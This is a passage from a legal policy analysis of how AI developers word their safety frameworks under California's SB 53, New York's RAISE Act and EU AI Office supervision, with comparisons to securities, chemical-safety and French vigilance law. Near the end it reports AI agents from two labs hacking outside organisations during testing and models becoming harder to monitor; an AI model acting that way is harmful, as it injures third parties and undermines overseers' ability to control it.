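Nike's later conduct complicates the prediction about wording. In 2005 it published another responsibility report, this time with the names and addresses of more than 700 contract factories. The list was far easier to check than Nike's earlier assurances that the factories obeyed the law. Nike may have learned from the lawsuit that verifiable facts are safer than broad claims about conduct it does not fully control, though pressure from activists could also explain the list.

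By then California voters had also approved Proposition 64, in November 2004, which limited private UCL suits to people who had lost money or property. Nike may therefore have resumed reporting because the threat of suits had eased, but the end of its own case would explain the timing equally well. Today a person in Kasky's position could not sue an AI developer under the UCL without such a loss, so the law should put less pressure on developers than it put on Nike.

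### What happened when shareholder suits became easier or harder

Studies of shareholder suits cover many more companies, but their findings conflict. Researchers found legal changes that altered the risk of a suit and then measured how much companies disclosed.

| Study | Legal change | Companies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) | A 1995 federal law made suits over forecasts harder | 523 American computer hardware, software and pharmaceutical firms | More forecasts after the law |
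| Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018) | State laws made suits on a company's behalf harder | Listed American companies, compared across states as the laws took effect | More disclosure where suits became harder |
| Houston, Lin, Liu and Wei (2019) | Legal events raised or lowered the expected cost of suits | Listed American companies, with unaffected firms for comparison | More forecasts when suits became costlier, fewer when they became cheaper |

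The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act protects a company's forecasts from many private suits if meaningful warnings accompany them. In *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms*, Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson found that after the act passed, more firms issued forecasts of earnings or sales, and the average number of forecasts rose. Both increases were statistically significant and were larger among firms that had faced a higher risk of litigation. The study's weakness is that it compares firms before and after a law that applied to all of them at once. Technology companies were booming in the late 1990s and may have had more good news to forecast, although this explains less well why the increases were larger among firms that had faced more litigation risk.

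Bourveau, Lou and Wang had a better comparison in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*. They studied derivative suits, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states adopted laws requiring shareholders to ask the board to act before suing, which made these suits much harder because boards usually refuse. Since the states acted in different years, the researchers could compare companies already subject to such a law with companies not yet subject to one. The affected companies issued more earnings forecasts and voluntary filings, and the management discussion in their annual reports grew longer. The effect came mainly from companies that had faced a higher risk of derivative suits or had less predictable businesses.

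Houston, Lin, Liu and Wei found the opposite in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*. They also compared affected companies with unaffected ones, but used legal events that raised or lowered the expected cost of litigation. Companies issued more forecasts when the threat of lawsuits rose and fewer when it fell. The response was stronger for bad news and among companies with a higher initial risk of being sued.

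These results are compatible because they involve different legal risks. The 1995 act made forecasts legally safer, so companies made more of them. But investors also sue when bad news suddenly drives down a share price, and a company can reduce that risk by warning them early. If such suits become less threatening, the company has less reason to give the warning. Derivative suits target directors personally, and directors may fear that anything the company publishes will help someone build a case against them.

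None of the three studies measured specificity as a reader of safety frameworks would understand it. A forecast of "between $1.90 and $2.10 a share" and a statement that earnings should improve can both count as disclosures, though only the first gives investors a figure to check. A longer management discussion may contain more facts or just more qualifications. European privacy policies grew by more than a third after the GDPR took effect, but their specificity barely improved, so it would be unwise to infer specificity from length.

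The comparison with safety frameworks is also imperfect because the disclosures in these studies were mostly voluntary, and because events soon show whether an earnings forecast was right, while an outsider may never learn whether a developer suspended a model on time. Still, the distinction between suits over statements and suits over surprises should apply to developers. A developer that makes promises risks claims under the UCL and for breach of express warranty, and one that stays silent about dangers risks claims for failure to warn. A company facing both risks could sensibly write more about what its models might do and less about how it will respond.

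## What the reviewer tests

Once somebody brings a case, the outcome depends on what the reviewer tests. The reviewer may test adherence, by comparing the framework with the developer's conduct, or adequacy, by comparing it with the danger. The American statutes add two more tests: whether something the developer said was materially false or misleading (truthfulness), and whether the framework covers the listed topics in enough detail (completeness).

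| Test | The reviewer's question | Wording it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Did you do what you wrote? | Few promises, with room to manoeuvre |
| Truthfulness | Was a statement materially false or misleading? | Accurate statements, or ones too general to be false |
| Completeness | Does the text cover the listed topics in enough detail? | Full descriptions, including full descriptions of discretion |
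| Adequacy | Is the framework good enough for the risk? | Stronger commitments, since phrasing alone helps little |

Both statutes penalise a developer for failing any of the first three. Completeness is covered by the penalty for failing to publish a "compliant document", which presumably means one with the content the law requires. Neither penalty section covers a developer that honestly publishes a weak framework and follows it. Both laws use the word "adequacy" only in the fourth of the ten topics, where the developer describes how it reviews the adequacy of its own mitigations.

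Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* argues that catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, but that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". It gives the law a safety score of 1 on a scale from 0 to 3, partly because SB 53 never prohibits a developer from deploying a model. The analysis grades the law against principles of the analysis's own choosing, so the low score partly reflects the legislature's different goals.

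### The 24-hour rule under each test

The tests can give different results for the same event. An example uses the invented 24-hour promise and its guarded version, which adds "reasonable steps" and "where practicable". A bad biological-weapons result arrives at 9 a.m. on Monday. Overnight, nobody can reach the engineer who controls access, and the model goes offline at 3 p.m. on Tuesday, after 30 hours. Some weeks later, the company releases a modified version of the model. The company must summarise the steps it took to fulfil the framework in its transparency report, where it writes that it followed the framework throughout.

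On adherence, the company broke the specific promise by acting six hours late, and the promise makes no exception for an engineer being asleep. Under the guarded version, the attorney general would have to show that it was practicable to suspend faster.

Whether the company was truthful depends mostly on its later report. If the framework contained the 24-hour rule, the claim to have followed the framework throughout is false, although the company could argue that six hours is not material. If the framework promised only reasonable steps, the same claim is hard to disprove. The original promise could also have been misleading when published, if the company knew it could not cut off access at night.

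A completeness test applies only to the text, so the six hours are irrelevant. The 24-hour rule specifies what happens after a bad result. "Reasonable steps" doesn't specify what the steps are or who judges what is practicable. That omission is probably acceptable in California but may not be in New York.

An adequacy reviewer could reject both versions. For a model that can help someone make a pathogen, 24 hours may be far too long, or the threshold may be so high that the rule never applies. The reviewer would probably trust the guarded version even less, because it guarantees no particular response. The promise to send the board a memorandum within 30 days would probably fail this test too, after passing the first three.

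The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was mainly about adherence, since nobody had to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough.

### "Approaches" and "handles"

The completeness test depends on a few words that differ between California's SB 53, as enacted, and the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of detail | "describes how" | "describes in detail how" |
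| What the developer describes | How it "approaches" each topic | How it "handles" each topic |
| Power to make rules | Only on federal substitutes for incident reporting | General power to implement the act |
| Instruction on interpretation | Courts must construe the act liberally | None |

Some lawyers see little or no difference between the two laws' framework requirements. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the laws "mandate identical frontier AI frameworks". Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, thinks the change of verb may have no practical effect, though "handles" may hint that New York expects companies to describe what they actually do rather than give a high-level description. Both are probably right that the verb matters little, but they leave "in detail" out of their paraphrases of New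 York's requirement, and that phrase is the more important difference.

New York's drafters copied most of the California sentence and added two words. Courts usually try to give added words some effect, and these would most naturally rule out descriptions that would pass in California. Since New York penalises a developer that fails to publish a compliant document, an attorney general could sue over a thin description alone, without proving that anyone misbehaved. Such suits would not need to succeed often to influence drafting. In the earlier calculation, a 3.75% chance of losing over vagueness was enough to make the specific promise safer.

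There is a gap in this argument, though. A company can describe a discretionary process in great detail:

> After a result above our biological-weapons threshold, the chief safety officer convenes the heads of security, research and policy within one working day. They consider the seven factors in Annex B, record their reasons, and may recommend that the chief executive suspend outside access.

This invented paragraph names the people involved, the deadline for the meeting and the factors to consider. It describes in detail how the company handles a bad result, but the company can still leave the model online. Requiring a description "in detail" therefore works best against missing or thin descriptions and against frameworks that put the real rules in an unpublished document. It may also work against an unexplained "where practicable". It does much less to limit the company's discretion and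 almost nothing to prevent a low promise, since that promise may be the most detailed sentence in the document.

A New York court might also hesitate to impose a $1 million penalty under an undefined phrase. The developer would say that it had no fair warning of how much detail was enough, and it could point to law firm summaries that treat the two states' requirements as identical. Those summaries have no legal authority, but they would help show that the requirement was unclear.

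Even under California's wording, a framework that says only "we take a careful approach to the security of model weights" arguably falls short, because it doesn't describe *how* the developer approaches that security. The sixth topic covers any criteria that trigger an update, so a developer that has such criteria cannot satisfy the law with a general remark about regular review. The instruction to construe the act liberally also supports a challenge to vague wording, as does the legislature's finding that the public needs "standardized, and objective reporting". But the legislature did not write "in detail". Elsewhere in the same section, it encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their transparency reports and states that they need not. A challenge in California to a framework that covers every topic vaguely therefore looks possible but rather weak.

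Both states' laws let a developer redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer has to describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A company that worries that detail would help thieves or competitors can therefore write a precise rule and redact it. If it writes a vague sentence instead, there may be no precise rule for an attorney general to find.

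Most developers will probably publish one framework for both states. If New York requires more detail, California's attorney general can then enforce that detail through the adherence duty, even though California law doesn't require developers to include it.

### Could New York define "in detail"?

Morrison Foerster calls the New York office's rulemaking authority broad, and the act also lets the office consider further reporting or publication requirements that would serve safety and transparency. A rule setting how much detail a framework needs would be an ordinary use of that authority and would address most of the complaint about fair warning.

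*Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987) shows the limits of this power. In that case, New York's highest court struck down indoor smoking rules that a state health council had written after the legislature repeatedly failed to agree on any. The court held that the council had made policy instead of filling in the details of a policy that legislators had chosen. Requiring frameworks to state a deadline for each response looks like filling in details, but capping that deadline at 24 hours looks more like making policy, particularly since the legislature gave up its ban on models that pose an unreasonable risk.

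The drafting history complicates even the modest version. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original act required a "safety and security protocol" that specified protections against critical harm, detailed the testing procedures and designated senior people responsible for compliance. The amendment replaced that list with California's topics. A developer could argue that the legislature dropped the named officer on purpose, so the office may not use the words "in detail" to restore that requirement. The office could answer that the ninth topic covers internal governance, and that a description of governance is hardly detailed if it omits the person in charge. The second argument seems slightly better, but a cautious office might ask only for a job title.

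In New York, a new research centre at Binghamton University will work with the office to review frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, and the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The centre's staff might well judge whether a framework is adequate as well as complete, but the act gives neither the office nor the centre the power to reject one. Finding a framework inadequate could embarrass the developer or prompt a new rule, but only a finding that it is incomplete could lead to a penalty.

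### What good faith excuses

Both statutes exempt a developer's statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The exemption applies to "this subdivision", which in each law contains only the bans on false and misleading statements. The duty to comply with the framework is in a different subdivision, and the penalty sections list a breach of that duty separately.

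If a faulty clock in the company's logging system recorded the 30-hour suspension as 22 hours, the safety chief might check the log and tell the public that the company met its deadline. Her statement would be false, but the company would not have broken the ban on false statements, because she believed what she said and had a sensible reason to. It would still have broken the 24-hour promise. Her good faith might persuade a judge to set a small penalty, because both laws tie the amount to severity, but the good-faith exception as written is no defence to breaking the promise.

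Even for the statement, a belief must have been reasonable as well as honest, so a safety chief who never looked at the log would probably lose the protection. National Law Review advises developers to give each commitment an owner, keep evidence of how their assessments informed decisions, and make their public commitments match their practice. Such records would help a developer prove adherence as well as good faith. The advice also gives drafters a reason to describe current practice instead of ambitions, which could make frameworks more accurate but less demanding.

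The split between the two duties has an awkward side effect on wording. A drafter can turn a promise into a statement of belief:

> We currently expect to be able to suspend outside access within 24 hours of a result above our biological-weapons threshold.

The sentence keeps the number and the trigger, so it looks specific and might count as detail in New York. But "we expect" doesn't commit the company to anything. If the company takes 30 hours, it can say it made no promise, and if someone calls the sentence misleading, it can say the expectation was honest and reasonable. An attorney general's best reply is that both states define a framework as a set of "protocols", and a list of expectations hardly qualifies as one. No court has decided the point, so for now a company can use "we expect" to protect itself at fairly little risk.

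A pending New York bill would require a senior officer to certify a developer's filings, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. An officer who had to sign would presumably ask her staff what supported any expectation stated in the filings, and she might ask them to delete it.

### Chemical plants and their own standards

Reviews of whether companies follow their own written rules predate AI safety frameworks. Since 1992 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has applied a process safety standard to plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. The standard leaves much of the engineering to the company. The employer must "establish and implement written procedures" to keep its equipment sound, and must correct equipment that falls outside the acceptable limits defined in the plant's own safety documents.

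A regulator can cite a plant for missing its own limit, even if the plant meets the looser limit in the published industry code. For example, if the code allows a pipe wall to wear down to 5 millimetres and the company's manual requires at least 6 (the numbers are invented), a wall of 5.5 millimetres meets the code but violates the manual.

Industry representatives objected that this penalised the companies with the strictest internal standards. A plant that had copied the code would have no violation, so the policy gave companies a reason to lower their internal standards to match the code, or to turn a stricter requirement into a recommendation. In guidance from 2015 and 2016, OSHA told inspectors that "shall" in a published engineering standard marks a mandatory minimum, while "should" marks a preferred approach. A plant's lawyer can use the same distinction and write that the wall "should"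 be at least 6 millimetres thick.

The companies that made this prediction would like fewer citations, and their objection doesn't establish how many plants rewrote anything. It does closely match the drafting model, and they raised it even though the penalties were small. In 2025 OSHA's maximum penalty was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one, a fraction of the maximum in California or New York.

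Chemical plants also have to meet an external minimum standard, which AI developers do not. OSHA requires equipment to comply with recognised and generally accepted good engineering practice, so a company that deletes its 6-millimetre rule still has to meet the published code's 5-millimetre minimum. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice, but they set no minimum for its commitments, so it can replace the 24-hour rule with a memorandum.

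### SEC v. SolarWinds

Cybersecurity offers a prominent earlier example of truthfulness review. The American company SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In 2020 it emerged that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates that up to 18,000 customers installed. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its head of information security for fraud, relying heavily on a "Security Statement" on the company's website.

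In the statement, SolarWinds made two checkable claims, that it enforced complex passwords and that it gave employees only the access they needed. According to the SEC, the company's own documents contradicted both. Many employees had administrator rights, and one password was "solarwinds123".

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claim over the Security Statement go forward because of its passages about passwords and access. He dismissed the claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts in which the company praised its commitment to security, because no reasonable investor would rely on such general statements. He also dismissed the claims over the company's risk warnings to investors, because he thought they disclosed the danger of an attack plainly enough.

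SolarWinds got into trouble because of the gap between its specific claims and its practice. Had it enforced the password rule, the sentence about passwords would have been harmless. A defence lawyer could still conclude from this ruling that a company should praise its security but never describe it. The same would apply to a developer's blog posts under the frontier statutes, since a vague boast is seldom *materially* false. But the page also had a commercial use, because SolarWinds could send it to customers who asked about security, and a few lines of general praise would not have answered them.

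The ruling has limited weight as a precedent. The judge had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true, and the SEC dropped the case in November 2025 without proving them. Securities fraud also requires intent or recklessness, which the frontier statutes don't, although their good-faith exception gives some of the same protection.

SolarWinds was free to leave passwords off its security page, but a large frontier developer's framework must describe how it secures its model weights, and leaving that out would fail the completeness test. The developer can still praise its security in general terms instead of giving facts, and whether that works depends on how much detail the reviewer demands.

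### France's vigilance law

France has gone furthest towards letting a court demand a better plan. Its vigilance law of March 2017 applies to companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. They must publish and effectively carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to human rights, health, safety and the environment, including harm by suppliers. The plan must include a map that identifies, analyses and ranks the risks, procedures for checking subsidiaries and suppliers, suitable action against the risks, a channel for alerts, and a system for monitoring the results. Anyone with a legitimate interest can give the company formal notice, wait three months, then ask a judge to order it to comply.

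Parliament had also wanted fines of up to €10 million, rising to €30 million if the failure caused harm. The Constitutional Council struck down the fines before the law took effect. It held that terms such as "reasonable vigilance measures" and "fundamental freedoms" were too imprecise to support a punishment, but it upheld the duty and the courts' power to order improvements to a plan. American courts accept "reasonable" as a legal standard more readily, but Governor Hochul objected to the first RAISE Act on much the same grounds.

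The first ruling on the merits came in December 2023, against La Poste, the French postal group. The trade union SUD PTT had sued after finding undocumented workers at subcontractors of La Poste's parcel businesses. The Paris court found the company's risk map too general to show which risks needed attention first. It ordered La Poste to produce a map that ranked its risks, to use that map as the basis for checking subcontractors, to set up an alert channel after consulting the unions, and to publish a genuine monitoring system. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in June 2025.

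The court refused SUD PTT's further request for particular measures against illegal work, holding that it could not choose the company's measures for it. So in its first full case, a law that looks like an adequacy test worked mostly as a demanding completeness test. That is understandable, since a judge doesn't need to know how to run a parcel depot to see that a risk map doesn't rank the risks. A judge reviewing an AI framework would know even less about biological-weapons evaluations, and would probably also feel safer ordering a clearer threshold than a lower one.

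The French remedy is a weak deterrent to vague drafting. The court attached no periodic penalty to its order, and the first such ruling came more than six years after the law. A company that cared only about money could publish a general plan, wait for a claimant, and improve the text if it lost. But the order applied directly to the plan's text, which a fine affects only indirectly. Neither frontier statute offers this remedy. Gluck lists injunctive relief among New York's remedies, but section 1427 of the amended act provides only for a civil penalty. An attorney general who wins a case over a vague framework can therefore collect a penalty without obtaining a better text.

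## Supervision by the EU AI Office

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, can press a company to improve the wording of its framework before anyone has sued or paid a fine. Every company that has signed the safety part of the Code of Practice gives the Office a full copy of its framework. The Office can ask what a sentence means and test the model it describes.

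### From Article 55 to a written framework

Article 55 of the AI Act sets four duties for providers of systemic-risk models but doesn't mention a safety framework. Providers can rely on a code of practice to show compliance until European standards are ready. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

The framework comes from the code's Safety and Security chapter, which independent experts drafted over nine months with comments from providers and civil society groups. The text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, implement it and keep it up to date. According to Lexis+, the March 2025 draft dropped key performance indicators and asked providers to define the criteria themselves. The final version still lets each provider decide how much risk is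 acceptable, but the provider has to explain why its standard is strict enough.

| Subject | What the code asks for | Room for guarded wording |
|---|---|---|
| When a risk is acceptable | "a description and justification of the systemic risk acceptance criteria" | Little, because a bare assurance justifies nothing |
| When to run lighter tests during development | "a description and justification of the trigger points" | Little |
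| When a model will reach the next risk tier | Estimates, which may be "time ranges or probability distributions", with their assumptions | Some, because a very wide range complies |
| Which safeguards each tier needs | "a high-level description" | A good deal |

Under another measure, risk tiers for the four risks that the code names (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) must be measurable and based on what the model can do. At least one must be a tier that the model has not yet reached, so a provider must decide how to recognise a dangerous capability before it appears.

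In the invented example of the 24-hour promise, the code would require a signatory to define the threshold that triggers its response in measurable terms and to defend it. The signatory could perhaps write only that it would "strengthen deployment safeguards" once the threshold is crossed, and call that a high-level description. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives its own interpretation of "high-level description" in a template framework written to match the code, which suggests that the phrase isn't self-explanatory. Every measure in the code is to be interpreted in light of the code's aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, so a framework that meets only the letter of the code is harder to defend.

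A signatory also commits to implementing the processes in its framework, which is the nearest European equivalent of the American adherence duty. At least once a year it must review whether the framework suits the risks and whether the company has followed it, and record any departures and the reasons for them. If the framework promised suspension within 24 hours and it took 30, the company would have to record the delay. It probably wouldn't have to if the framework promised only "reasonable steps, where practicable", so even the company's own review gives drafters a reason to hedge.

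### Who sees the text, and when

A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before it releases the model. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

Suppose a new provider notifies the Commission on 1 June 2027 and wants to release its model on 30 June. The four-week limit falls on 29 June, but the two-week limit requires the provider to confirm its framework by 16 June. It must then give the AI Office the text by 23 June, one week before release. In a week, the Office can read the framework and send questions, but it can hardly dispute a biological-weapons threshold and get a new draft. The code also doesn't require the Office's approval for release. The Office has more time with later models, since the same framework usually covers them.

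By the time it releases a model, the signatory must also send a report on the model's risks and safeguards, which lets officials compare the framework with the signatory's practice.

The public may see much less of a framework than the AI Office does. A signatory has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. These limits matter less for the largest American developers, because California already requires them to publish a framework.

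### Questions, tests, orders and fines

The European Commission calls the AI Office's "technical compliance dialogues" with providers a "first tool of choice" and says that the Office may turn to its formal powers if dialogue is not enough.

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the documents that a provider has drawn up under the Act and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If a framework commits to suspension "where practicable", an official could therefore ask when suspension would not be practicable and how often the company has relied on the exception, and could request the relevant logs.

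**Model evaluations.** Under Article 92, as worded on ai-act-law.eu, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* adds that outside experts can run the evaluation and that the Commission can request access to the model, including its source code. An evaluation can reveal problems that reading a company's framework would not. For example, a company might have a precise threshold and a precise response, but interpret each worrying result as falling just short of the threshold.

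**Required measures.** The European Commission's *Article 93* lists what the Commission may request next:

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- mitigation measures, where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

The first item leaves out Article 55, the article a framework is meant to satisfy, so on a literal reading the Commission cannot simply order a provider to rewrite a vague framework. Article 53 partly fills this gap by requiring technical documentation, which for systemic-risk models includes a detailed description of how the provider evaluates them. But that covers tests better than it covers what a company does after a bad result. To change the rest of a framework, the Commission would have to negotiate or threaten a fine for infringing Article 55.

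**Binding commitments.** Article 93 also allows negotiation. If a provider offers to take measures to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to the way companies settle EU competition cases.

Microsoft's fine under EU competition law shows the risk of making an exact commitment. In 2009 the company agreed to show European Windows users a screen offering a choice of web browsers. A Windows update omitted the screen from May 2011 to July 2012, and about 15 million users never saw it. Microsoft blamed a technical error, but in March 2013 the Commission fined it €561 million. The commitment was so specific that Microsoft could dispute almost nothing except the amount. Competition law expressly allows a fine for breaking a binding commitment, but the AI Act's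 article on fines doesn't list this as a separate ground, so the power to impose such a fine is less certain under the Act.

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringed the Act, mishandled an information request, refused access to a model or ignored a required measure. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover for failing to provide information or access properly. The European Commission's text of Article 101 doesn't include this lower ceiling, so the 3% ceiling appears to apply to misleading answers as well as dangerous models.

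The AI Act's article on fines requires the Commission to take into account commitments that the provider made in a code of practice or under Article 93, but it doesn't specify whether they should lower or raise the fine. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat them as a possible reason for leniency, which makes sense if the provider honored demanding commitments but infringed the Act in some other way. If the provider broke its commitments, their wording could help prove negligence by showing that the provider knew what care required.

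Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The provider can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the Court can review all of the Commission's decisions under the Act, so a provider could also contest an order to withdraw a model.

Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its compliance is proven could hurt providers more than a one-time penalty.

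### How supervision could change the wording

In the earlier drafting calculation, a reviewer who only asked for a better draft had almost no effect because the request put no burden on the developer, whereas real questions take up lawyers' and engineers' time. Such questions also matter more in Europe because a broken promise is less likely to lead to a fine there.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the Commission treats one in ten proven breaches of a framework as an infringement of the Act and fines the company $60 million for each infringement. The average loss per proven breach is then $6 million. If guarded wording lowers the yearly chance of a proven breach by 3.75 percentage points, it saves $225,000 a year. But if it also prompts questions from the supervisor that cost $250,000 a year to answer, a specific promise is slightly cheaper. If the Commission instead treats half of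 proven breaches as infringements, guarded wording saves $1.125 million a year and is cheaper even with the cost of the questions. A supervisor who wants detail therefore has a reason to ask many questions and to be slow to punish a company for missing a target that it set for itself.

A provider can answer the AI Office's questions precisely without rewriting its framework. It can keep "reasonable steps, where practicable" in the text and explain in a letter that this currently means about 24 hours. The letter has to be accurate, because a misleading answer can lead to a fine. But it describes only present practice and doesn't commit the provider to the same practice next year, and the public never sees it. The framework may therefore stay vague unless officials insist on changes to it.

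Providers may also learn the least the AI Office will accept, as their advisers pass on phrases that it has already accepted. A template such as METR's helps providers cover every subject, but it also makes it easier for them all to use the same wording. If officials had read a vague phrase for two years without objecting, a company could later cite that in its defence, and it would be harder to show that the company was negligent to rely on the phrase.

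An ambitious promise still gives officials a standard to hold the company to, and a company that forecasts a dangerous capability for next spring can hardly claim later that the danger was unforeseeable. The code's demand for a state-of-the-art framework, however, pushes companies to promise more. Once one provider commits to a 24-hour deadline, its competitors have to explain why 30 days is good enough. But providers can foresee this, so each has a reason not to go first.

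A precise but weak promise, such as sending the board a memorandum within 30 days, is harder to defend in the EU than under the American statutes, because the EU requires the provider to justify how it keeps the risk acceptable.

### Whether private submission brings candour

Submitting a framework privately removes several reasons for caution, because competitors can't copy the thresholds, attackers can't learn which safeguards are weak, and claimants can't quote the text in a lawsuit. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Under the code, the AI Office will treat information about future plans as subject to change, and reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

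The official who reads the private version of a company's framework works for the Commission, which can impose the fine. A company might tell a consultant that its 24-hour rule tends to fail at weekends, but it would think harder before telling the Commission.

The private European version might not stay private. California's SB 53 defines a framework by its function, so the state's attorney general could demand that version and argue that the developer must follow it too. The attorney general could also use any differences between the two versions to argue that the published one was misleading. A careful lawyer would probably draft both with these risks in mind.

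The available evidence is mixed, and it concerns incidents rather than frameworks. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission about their models' attacks on other companies before the public knew. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press and still lacked a complete picture. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, so the gaps don't necessarily mean that anyone hid anything.

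Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can notice a breach. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because OpenAI had published it. According to Help Net Security, the AI Office's general complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about model providers' duties. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about that model's provider, and people with inside knowledge can use an anonymous whistleblower tool. Enforcing a private promise would therefore depend on officials and insiders.

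Confidentiality probably helps with thresholds and security measures, where companies have legitimate reasons not to publish. It seems much less likely to make a company admit that it often misses its own deadlines.

### Companies that did not sign

The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta was the most prominent exception when Christoph wrote in May 2026. It had objected in 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

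| Provider | What it must show on safety | What it must show on transparency and copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | That it follows the code, including the framework measures | That it follows the code |
| Signed only the safety chapter (xAI) | That it follows the code, including the framework measures | That its own methods are adequate |
| Signed nothing (Meta) | That its own methods are adequate | That its own methods are adequate |

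The code remains the standard even for companies that have not signed it, because the Commission's guidelines suggest that they compare their measures with the code's and explain the gaps. Christoph notes that non-signatories can also expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. A company that does not sign avoids promising the Commission that it will write or follow a framework, but a non-signatory such as Meta could write less at first and have to explain more later.

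The first requests fit this pattern only partly. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set sent to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal dialogues. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider about safety because it had already been in close contact with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). So some companies seem to have avoided a request by cooperating. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole code, have received the most pointed questions so far.

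### The record since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information about three weeks later. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August, so at least some must have been sent by then. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, says that providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55.

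The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that nobody has to answer a simple request about an AI system, although a misleading answer can lead to a fine. For models, Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from other requests and requires the provider to "supply the information requested".

The safety questions covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office considered insufficient. Constantin relays the Euronews report and did not verify it independently.

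On 6 November the Commission sent both companies a second round of questions. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, it asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Officials were still analysing the answers to the August requests. Virkkunen said that information requests always come first and that formal investigations could follow.

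The reported questions raise a problem about what a framework has to cover, though none of them concerns its wording. The incidents happened during testing, and Constantin reports that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and the code commits signatories to managing risks during development as well as after release. If the lawyers are right, a signatory that failed to manage risks during testing would still have broken its commitment under the code, but the Commission could not fine it for that alone. A drafter who expects the lawyers' view to prevail therefore has a reason to write as little as possible about testing. California's SB 53 limits that option by requiring a framework to cover catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use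 of its models.

Staffing will affect how many frameworks officials can question closely. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The experts who drafted the code's safety chapter had recommended 100 people in the safety unit and 200 in all. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties. On that assumption, 40 people would mean roughly three to eight for each provider, whereas California plans to hire one AI expert. But the same 40 people must also evaluate models and follow up incidents, and Christoph doubts that there are enough qualified outside evaluators to help them.

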